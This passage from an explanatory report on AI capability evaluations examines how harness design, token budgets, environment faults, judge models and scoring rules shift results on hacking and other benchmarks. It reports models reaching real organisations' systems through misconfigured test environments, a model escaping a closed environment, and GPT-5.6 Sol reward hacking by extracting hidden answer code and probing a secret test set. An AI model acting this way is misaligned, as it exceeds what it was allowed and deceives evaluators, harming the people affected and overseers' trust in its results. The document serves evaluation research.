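Scores averaged over more attempts differ less by chance. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. With one prompt, Model F's overall InterCode score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points from attempt to attempt. If two teams each ran the suite once with that prompt, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.5 × √2 ≈ 8 points, even with identical setups. If each team averaged ten attempts, it would be about 2.5 points. Seah and colleagues found that most of the reduction in uncertainty came in the first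 five attempts.

To test the effect of tools, the institutes removed the model's direct access to either Python or Bash, but left both programs installed and didn't change the prompt, which still mentioned the missing tool. Scores fell only slightly, because the models found workarounds such as starting Python from Bash. But on InterCode, removing the Python tool increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A second team that forgot to give the model the tool might get nearly the right score and never notice the mistake, unless it compared its token use with the first team's. With a lower token limit, the same mistake could have reduced the score considerably.

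Changing the prompt didn't help either model. Model E's average on InterCode was 67.5% with the ordinary prompt, 62.0% with additional instructions to reason step by step and 62.8% with a worked example. These differences weren't significant in the main analysis. In the pilot, the step-by-step prompt had produced the highest SQuAD score. The models and tasks were different, so the two results don't conflict, but they suggest that a team shouldn't assume a prompt that helped on one test will help on another.

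### Faults that every team inherits

Some attempts failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking ability. The models worked inside virtual machines (simulated computers) that had problems such as missing files and unresponsive services. Seah and colleagues searched the InterCode transcripts for phrases that indicate such problems, and found such phrases in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

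One task required a file from the internet. The researchers could open it in an ordinary browser, but the virtual machine couldn't reach it, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and the researchers attribute four failures out of ten to this mistake.

These percentages do not show how many failures the faults caused. A model can meet an error message, work around it and then fail for another reason, and according to the paper, a more capable model would probably have solved the affected tasks anyway. The threefold difference between the models is also odd, since they worked in the same environments and a separate scan by a language model found a broadly similar pattern of problems for both. The keyword search results may partly reflect differences in what the two models tried or how they described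 it.

Still, the faults could affect the comparison between the models. If every flagged attempt would have succeeded in a working environment, the InterCode scores above would rise from 67.5% to 67.5 + 0.13 × 32.5 ≈ 72% for Model E, and from 56.5% to 56.5 + 0.40 × 43.5 ≈ 74% for Model F. Model E's 11-point lead would become a deficit of about 2 points. This upper limit is rough because the scores come from runs at a temperature of 1.0, while the search covered the runs at 0.7. The true correction is probably much smaller, but it is hard to say how much of the lead reflects hacking ability until someone repairs the machines and reruns the affected tasks.

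Running the test at three institutes doesn't solve this problem if they all use the same faulty files. Suppose the error in each team's score has a part s that the teams share, and a part u of its own. If teams A and B test the same configuration c, their scores are

Y_A = T(c) + s + u_A and Y_B = T(c) + s + u_B

and the gap between them is u_A − u_B. The shared error cancels out, so the teams can agree perfectly however large it is. Shared code makes it easier to find mistakes in how each team ran the test, and harder to find mistakes in the test itself. To find those, at least one team has to solve the tasks by hand, or write its own version of the environment.

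### One contractor, several developers

Several AI developers had used test environments with the same fault, which came to light in the summer of 2026. Some environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers, could reach the internet although they were supposed to be isolated. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations while trying to complete Irregular's tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six such runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither company knew that the environments were connected.

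OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had reached a real website from an Irregular environment with the same kind of fault. Meta made its own disclosure a day later, according to *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a Tech Trenches blog article that also links a later Google disclosure to Irregular. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

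These cases differ from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out of a closed environment. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) warns against treating the summer's incidents as one repeated failure. Escape from a closed environment is evidence about what a model can do, but if the environment was open all along, getting out mostly shows how the evaluators had set it up.

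The developers had different models, staff and policies, but a fault at their common supplier could affect all of their results. Internet access could raise or lower a model's score. The model might look up a technique or download a better tool, and score higher than it would in isolation. Or it might use up its budget on a real company unrelated to the task, and fail. In four of Anthropic's runs, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and turned to a real company with the same name. The fault could also distort comparisons between developers, since some models would use the open connection more than others.

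Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't report in these accounts whether any scores changed. The six runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, out of 141,006, would hardly change an average score. But that count wouldn't include runs in which a model only read a helpful web page. Finding out whether the open connection affected the scores would require checking every successful run for outside help, or repeating a sample in a closed environment.

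The fault also made the written record wrong. Anyone replicating one of these tests would have read that the models had no internet access, built an isolated environment to match, and so tested a different configuration from the original.

It is still unclear how far the problem extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario and puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. A fault in one scenario affects only the customers who used it, but a fault in the isolation controls could affect everything that ran behind them. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests. His statement fits Anthropic's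 account somewhat better. The Record notes that Irregular's account gives no total number of incidents.

Part of the trouble arose because Irregular had invented a company as the target of one scenario without realising that its name happened to match a real web domain. People register new domains all the time, so a name that was safe when the designers chose it may not be safe a year later. A test can therefore become faulty between two runs even if nobody edits it, and Irregular now recommends checking the names before each run. Irregular's usual schedule of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations leaves little time for such checks, and the trouble often started hundreds of steps into a run.

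UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access in a cyber-range test that began on 25 July, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this decision from Irregular's misconfiguration. As with the SQuAD prompts, UK AISI had chosen a different method, and its scores are for models with internet access. In this test too, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took actions outside the range. According to OpenAI, UK AISI had told the models which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. These incidents are a serious containment problem, but they don't make the description of the configuration wrong.

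When a contractor discovers a fault, its customers need to know which of their results it affects. A commentary in SC Media proposes keeping a dated record for each run of the environment's version, the actual network access, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards. It also proposes that contracts require contractors to report faults they find during another customer's test, and to trace a customer's past runs on request. A promise that an environment is isolated is of little use, since Irregular's customers had understood theirs to be isolated. The contractor has to test the connection, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run and keeping the result.

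### Two evaluators, one frontier model

The joint exercises used open models, which every team could run for itself, but developers and regulators are usually more interested in the newest closed models. The most useful evidence about those would come from two organizations testing the same model for the same danger and publishing enough detail to explain any disagreement.

OpenAI and SecureBio both tested o3 on virology in 2025, as described in the previous section. Their scores differed by 15 points, at least partly because SecureBio used a harder version of the questions. The choice of method also determined whether o3 looked any better than its predecessor at something that could help make a biological weapon.

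The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 449 evaluation reports by outside bodies from March 2023 to August 2026, which could be searched for more cases of two teams running the same test. It studied how companies respond to such reports, not how often evaluators disagree. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have responded privately, but if an outside body's finding differs from the developer's own, readers often won't find a public explanation.

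Two evaluators can also wrongly believe that they are testing the same system. In the runs at Irregular, Anthropic's models lacked the filters and monitoring that protect the public version, but they still had their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well. Two evaluators might both report that they had switched the safeguards off, even though one tested a model that refuses some tasks and the other tested a model that refuses hardly any.

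Suppose a developer reports that its model takes over a cyber range in 45% of attempts, and a government institute reports 20%. The simplest check is to mark both sets of transcripts with the same scorer, which doesn't require running the model again. If the gap persists, the institute can run the developer's exact setup on its own machines. If the model then scores near 45%, the teams probably chose different prompts, tools or budgets. If it still scores near 20%, the cause is more likely the institute's machines or the version of the model it received. The institutes in the pilot could compare code and transcripts because they had agreed to share them. An outside evaluator with a few days of access to an unreleased model may see neither the developer's code nor its transcripts, in which case it can report that the results differ but can't determine why.

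## How harness, tools and budget change the result

Changing the harness or budget has moved scores by tens of points in some tests and hardly at all in others, so a team that reruns a test needs to know how sensitive its scores are to these changes.

### How a harness acts on a score

A harness runs the model in a loop. On each turn, it sends the model the task and the history so far, finds and runs any command in the reply, and adds the output to the history. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or gives up, or when the run reaches a limit on tokens, turns or time.

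If evaluators give a model a tool for running code, it can write a program to search for an answer instead of working it out by hand. If the harness accepts only one answer, the model can't recover from a careless mistake. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models resubmit answers up to 999 times and credited the best one. This raised scores on five general benchmarks by 6 to 17 points over the first answer alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, retries added 25 points when the harness reported whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an exploit worked, but someone who asks for laboratory advice usually has no quick way to check it.

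The token budget depends on how the harness handles the history. A model can take in only so much text at once, its context window, and many harnesses resend the whole history at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After n steps the model has read about

2,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. If the budget counts everything the model reads, 2.5 million tokens run out at about step 50. Ten million last only twice as long, to step 100. By then the history is 200,000 tokens long, which fills the smallest context window among the models in McFadyen and colleagues' study. The harness now has to remove something, and a bigger budget is of no use unless it does this well.

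Truncation, the crude way to shorten a model's message history, deletes the oldest messages. Compaction replaces them with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. McFadyen and colleagues' harness compacts the history whenever it passes 130,000 tokens. If each summary came to 10,000 tokens, the model would read an average of about 70,000 tokens per step, and a budget of 100 million tokens would last about 1,400 steps.

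### A long task with and without compaction

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes its model GPT-5.6 Sol playing a six-level puzzle game from ARC-AGI-3, a test of general capability in which players must work out the rules themselves. No leading model had got past the game's first level with the benchmark's official harness.

That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn, with less and less of the evidence it had gathered. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol solved all six levels. Across the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as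 much output as before.

OpenAI changed both settings together, so these scores don't show the effect of compaction alone. It was also testing its own model. However, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a large effect too, on games it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, with a "Provider Adapter" that preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

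Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. A team that had only the standard harness would conclude that reasoning effort greatly affects the score, but with the adapter it made almost no difference. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

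The closest evidence for dangerous capabilities is that GPT-5.5 performed better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction. This is again a developer's test of its own model, but the result is plausible because attacking a network requires keeping track of which machines the model controls and which passwords it has found.

### What a larger budget buys

UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI gave three of the newest models 10 attempts each with up to 100 million tokens. Several older models had 10 or 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five at larger budgets, so their results at those budgets are less certain.

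OpenAI cites UK AISI's range tests as showing an improvement of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, which is a maximum rather than a typical gain. If the figure is relative, a model that averaged 10 steps would reach about 16. The budget had a starker effect on complete takeovers. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a team that stopped at 10 million would have reported that every model failed.

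Some models do level off. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on this range and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low level of performance, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had stopped at a high one, though the earlier version had still been improving.

Larger budgets also helped on shorter hacking tasks. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, which an attacker could easily afford, but the total grows quickly for evaluators who need to run many tasks repeatedly.

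The study suggests looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest, because beyond that point extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to study an attacker who is short of money, but it could miss tasks that succeed only after a long, expensive run, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

In the 2025 joint exercise, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gained the two open models hardly any successes, and returns had diminished before 1 million. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, the harder set of tasks. Doubling the limit still did not improve its results. Model F usually stopped long before the limit, so its results are weak evidence of what it could have done if the harness had kept it working.

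Differences between the models explain much of the contrast. UK AISI and Irregular each gave older and newer models the same kind of harness, and the newer ones gained more from large budgets. Until about November 2025, many models' performance levelled off early because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could understate what more capable models can do.

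Longer tasks also need larger token budgets. UK AISI compared the time humans need for 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. Tokens rose with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes humans ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. There is a lot of scatter around this trend, but it means that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for a serious attack.

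The size of a gain also depends on the budget the evaluators start from. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests commonly use with much larger ones. The last column below shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
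|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench scores rise nearly as much as FrontierMath scores, though the FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on only 12 tasks. TerminalBench's total gain looks small because its budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving on it at the largest budget. HealthBench scores stay flat as the budget grows under this harness.

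*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends comparing budgets by taking completed runs and counting a success only if it came within the lower limit. The joint exercise simulated smaller budgets in the same way. This removes chance differences between separate runs, but it assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tight limit. That may be wrong if the harness shows the model how many tokens remain. *Beyond Success Rate* also found that higher spending doesn't always lead to a higher score. On a test of defensive security work, GPT-5.5 spent almost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and scored lower.

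### Harnesses a model was not trained on

A harness can suit some models better than others because of how developers trained the models. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four fine-tuned open coding models on four harnesses, using the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. Every model lost performance on at least one harness it hadn't trained with. One model, trained on runs from a harness called OpenHands, solved 49.7% of the issues there but only 20.4% on mini-swe-agent, a harness that offers little beyond a command line. Another fell from 52.6% on OpenHands to 8.4% on OpenCode because it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode couldn't read.

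Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences between harnesses to fine-tuning, because the base models' scores varied less. Their scores did vary less in percentage points, but one base model fell from 29.0% to 8.0%, a larger proportional drop than from 49.7% to 20.4%. The researchers also took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from published results and ran the other three harnesses themselves, so part of each gap may come from different teams running the tests.

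Even so, an evaluator who tests every open model in one in-house harness could underestimate the models trained in a different one. Commercial models may have the same problem. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in context, so a harness that discards that reasoning tests them under conditions that differ from their training.

### Failures that better elicitation would fix

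When a model fails, evaluators must decide whether to improve the setup or accept the failure. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines call a failure spurious if it has little to do with capability and a simple fix would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and a model that quits with most of its budget left. METR would correct these even in the final test, either by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or counting the attempt as a success. Counting the attempt as a success is cautious, but it overstates the score if the model would have failed later anyway.

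A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce such failures on practice tasks, then leave uncorrected any that remain in the final test. METR also recognises tradeoff failures, where a fix for one task would hurt performance on another. For example, making a model check every step may prevent mistakes on a short task but exhaust the budget on a long one. Evaluators can correct tradeoff failures by hand, or look for a general fix on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain.

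By these criteria, the coding model's failure was spurious, because OpenCode couldn't read its commands. Model F's tendency to stop early is probably a spurious failure too, so its flat results are partly a failure of elicitation. Model E's long, unproductive attempts look more like a tradeoff, because persistence helps on some tasks.

What counts as a real failure can change. In 2024 METR's examples of real failures included the difficulty of compressing everything a model needs for a long task into its context window. By 2026 OpenAI offered compaction as a setting any developer could turn on. METR described its categories as informed guesses that it hadn't tested experimentally. Evaluators should treat a "real" failure as one that nobody has found a good fix for yet.

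METR also proposes that evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that another team then try to find one, which would be useful in any replication. Newer guidance puts more weight on the budget. McFadyen and colleagues ask evaluators to report performance over a range of budgets and to justify their rules on retries and feedback based on the kind of actor they have in mind. OpenAI wants reports to include the expected cost per success where possible. UK AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks.

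### A shared harness or a tailored one

UK AISI deliberately uses a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to track hacking ability over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

A shared harness also prevents a developer from gaining an advantage through extra engineering, which is why ARC Prize uses a standard one. When Astra came out, news coverage widely compared its 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did the same. On the same standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

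OpenAI has an interest in promoting its own products, but it is right to object that a generic harness can leave out features that ordinary users have. Someone who misused Sol through ChatGPT or Codex would have retained reasoning and compaction, so a test without those features would measure a weaker system than the one that person would use.

A shared harness isn't entirely neutral either if it resembles the one that some of the models trained with. Giving every model the same budget can also make progress look too slow if that budget is too small. When UK AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the task length at which the strongest models succeed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. (The second figure is probably an extrapolation, since UK AISI says the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.) For models released over the past year, the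 trend became about 60% steeper.

The tailored harness should take priority in decisions about capability thresholds, because an attacker will use whatever works. To track progress, evaluators need the same harness for every model and a wide range of budgets. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels each one. A team that can't run both tests in full could use the shared harness for every task and a tailored one for a sample, which would give some idea of how much the shared harness misses.

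### When a score is only a lower bound

Let T* be the best success rate a model could reach with any harness and budget within the attacker's means. The rate for any one such configuration c can't be higher:

T(c) ≤ T*

A score minus its margin of error is therefore a lower bound on T*, if the successes don't include reward hacking. Evaluators need evidence that more effort wouldn't raise the score before they treat it as an estimate of T* itself.

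They can begin with the end of the budget curve. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score in percentage points and B is the largest budget. They treat growth as weak if g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. On 100 tasks with five runs each, that is one or two successes out of 500, so a couple of lucky runs can decide whether the curve counts as flat.

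A stopping rule can also flatten the curve. McFadyen and colleagues' harness ended a run when the model gave three similar answers in a row. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of runs ended that way and 2% ran out of tokens. A larger token budget couldn't have helped the 98%, but a harness that pushed the model to try a new approach might have.

Evaluators should call the score a lower bound if the curve is still rising, if a stopping rule has flattened it, if they have tried only one harness, or if the failed transcripts contain many spurious failures. Otherwise, they can reasonably describe the score as the best performance they could find.

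A lower bound can show that a model is over a threshold, but not that it is under one. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate. UK AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, about 5.4 points, the model crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens. A team that stopped at 2 million would have an accurate score of 5% but no grounds for calling the model safe. It could try to extrapolate from smaller budgets, but UK AISI still considers it an open question whether small-budget runs can predict large-budget ones.

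## How scoring and analysis change the result

Two teams can use the same harness and budget, or even the same transcripts, and still publish different results. Once the runs are over, each team has to decide what counts as a success, who or what will judge the runs, which runs to leave out and which statistical model to fit.

### What counts as a success

Many hacking tests give credit only if the model captures the flag. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) instead divides each task into milestones and gives partial credit for reaching them. The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model finishes three tasks out of ten and reaches no milestones on the rest, while another reaches 60% of the milestones on every task but finishes none. Pass/fail scoring gives them 30% and 0%, but partial credit gives them 30% and 60%. Pass/fail is the better guide if an attacker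 gains nothing from an unfinished intrusion, while partial credit is more useful if a person could take over where the model stopped.

In the fraud and data-leak strand of the 2025 joint exercise, the pass criteria combined safety with competence. When a request was malicious, a run passed only if the model refused outright. When a request was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, a run failed if the model refused or couldn't use its tools. Under these rules, human annotators passed on average about 46% of Model A's runs and 23% of Model B's. Seah and colleagues report that models failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A team that counted technical failures separately could have reported a better safety record from the same transcripts.

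### Checking a judge model against people

Reading transcripts is slow. The human raters in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* often needed several hours per transcript at first, and less than an hour once they knew the tasks. Teams therefore have a judge model do most of the scoring and compare its scores with human labels on a sample.

The raters should follow written rules and shouldn't see the judge's marks. The team should also measure how well the raters agree, because if they can't agree, the rules are probably too vague for a judge model as well. If the team has rewritten the judge's instructions to fit one set of transcripts, it needs to measure the judge's accuracy on new ones.

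The joint exercise used two judge models. Seah and colleagues found that Model C disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%. Across languages, the rates ranged from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D. Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

Some of the disagreements were about how much compliance counts as a failure. When a model began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked the run as a failure because the model had partly complied, but some judge models passed it because the harm was incomplete. Other mistakes are harder to defend, such as when a judge noted that the model had started the task and then classified the run as an outright refusal. The exercise's conclusion was that judge models can indicate a direction but can't reliably replace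 people for this work. It tested only two judges, in 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Agreement beyond chance

A disagreement rate of 28% sounds tolerable until we compare it with a judge that does no work. Since people passed only about 23% of Model B's runs, a judge that failed every one of them without reading it would disagree with people about 23% of the time. Across both models, it would disagree about 35% of the time, which is only 7 points worse than Model D. (These figures are rough, because the annotators left some runs unclassified.)

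Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose people and a judge model label the same 100 runs:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
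| People: success | 6 | 4 |
| People: failure | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 90 runs, so p₀ = 0.90. People call 10% of the runs successes and the judge calls 12% successes, so

pₑ = (0.10 × 0.12) + (0.90 × 0.88) = 0.804

and κ = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49. A judge that marked all 100 runs as failures would also agree with people on 90 of them, but its chance agreement would be 0.90 too, and its kappa would be zero.

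A small drop in percent agreement between judges can accompany a much larger drop in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used two judge models to look for reward hacking in machine-learning tasks. They agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, with a kappa of 0.87. On one type of task, they agreed on 86.4% of runs, with a kappa of 0.52. The judges had applied different thresholds for what counted as noise.

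Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. It also changes with the share of successes in the sample, so kappas from two very different samples aren't comparable. In small samples, it is imprecise. With only 100 runs, the 95% interval around the 0.49 above is roughly 0.2 to 0.8. A team can avoid most of these problems by publishing the four counts in the table alongside the kappa.

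### How accurate judges are in practice

Experts often disagree, which makes it hard to say how accurate a judge model is. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, found an average kappa of 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between an expert and the better judge model. It warns that the higher figure shows agreement with a noisy panel and doesn't make the judge better than the experts. The experts also fell short of the minimum levels of agreement that the study had set in advance as a condition for calling a judge adequate.

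An LLM judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on the human standard chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Both figures are correct, but a team that reported only the 83% would make its judge look much better.

For chemical and biological risks, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, had three experts score how usable a model's harmful answers would be. The experts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The judge model ranked the answers in a moderately similar order to the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but its scores averaged 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. If the threshold were 50, a model that the experts scored at 35 could score above it with the judge. Jin and colleagues therefore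 use the judge's scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes checking the automated judge for its long-form biological questions against one trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusting the marking scheme and the judge in response to the expert's feedback. That probably improved the judge, but one expert can't show whether other experts would have given the same marks. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how closely human graders agree when people do the marking, and that would be just as useful when experts are used to check an automated judge.

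In cybersecurity, the results depend on what the judge has to decide. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how well models respond to a break-in, has judges score separate checkpoints against a marking scheme. The judges were slightly stricter than a security expert but agreed with the expert very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 (a measure of agreement that penalises small differences less than large ones).

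Detecting cheating takes more interpretation. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and had no known misses on clearly specified programming problems, but many judges missed reward hacking on a problem with a faulty test case. *EvilGenie* predicts that cheating will also be harder to detect in larger programs. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) uses a judge to distinguish real exploitation from gaming in offensive hacking tests. It cites earlier work by Yuan and colleagues in which the best model was right about safety risks in only 74% of 569 records.

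Adding a second judge model doesn't necessarily prevent scoring errors, because both models can make the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* compared its judges with people on a deliberately difficult sample. When both judges agreed with each other, people agreed with them in only 18 of 23 cases. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary runs.

Evaluators who want to compare two models also need to know whether the judge is equally lenient to both. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a UK AISI paper, propose a regression for this. In simplified form,

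score = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M + β₃GM

where G is 1 if the judge model gave the score and 0 if a person did, and M is 1 for the second of the two tested models and 0 for the first. If β₁ is 10 and β₃ is zero, the judge gives both models 10 points too many compared with people, and the gap between them is still right. If β₃ is 5, the judge favors the second model by 5 points and distorts the comparison. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their paper doesn't show how large these biases are in dangerous-capability tests.

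### What to do with runs in which the model cheated

Once judges find cheating, evaluators still have to decide how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a secret test set.

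Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 1/6 if cheating counts as failure, 1/3 if the evaluators discard those runs, and 4/6 if cheating counts as success. The same choice greatly changed Sol's estimated horizon.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model couldn't have done the task honestly |
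| Discard the run | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The remaining runs show how the discarded ones would have gone |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Cheating shows the same ability as doing the task |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring what the model demonstrably did, but it can understate capability because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, since finding an answer file is usually much easier than doing the work. Discarding the runs with cheating works only if the model cheats about as often on runs where it would have succeeded as on runs where it would have failed. If it turns to cheating when it gets stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable.

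Discarding runs also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR reported in January that its suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so losing several of them leaves little data for estimating where the curve falls to 50%. This helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of the three estimates robust, because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The two larger figures are also far beyond the 16 hours its suite can reliably measure. The 11.3-hour figure is within that range, but it isn't a safe lower bound, since any cheating METR missed would have counted as success. The amount of cheating may also depend on the wording of the prompts and task instructions, so another team could find a different amount even with the same scoring rule.

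METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is reasonable evidence, but less independent than a successful measurement would have been.

Review for reward hacking roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4, from about 13 hours to about 6. For Sol, the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. Readers who disagree with the disqualification rule can then see how a different one would change the result.

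### Other exclusions

Annotators in the joint exercise could mark a run "NA" if they couldn't assess it, for example because of a technical failure. Seah and colleagues excluded these runs when they calculated how often judges disagreed with people, but defined the pass rate as passes divided by all tasks. If annotators pass 40 runs out of 100, fail 40 and mark 20 as NA, the pass rate is 40% by this definition and 50% without the NA runs. Some annotators used NA much more readily than others, so part of the difference in pass rates between two languages could come from the annotators.

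The exercise's organisers also suggest considering whether to exclude tasks on which models repeatedly fail because of faults in the environment. A team that does this should exclude the whole task for every model, because removing only the failed runs would keep any successes on the same task and raise the score. The team also has to report how many tasks it removed, because if the faults mainly affect the hardest tasks, removing them makes the test easier.

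### Fitting the curve

Even if two teams agree on how to mark every run, they can get different horizons from the same marks. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

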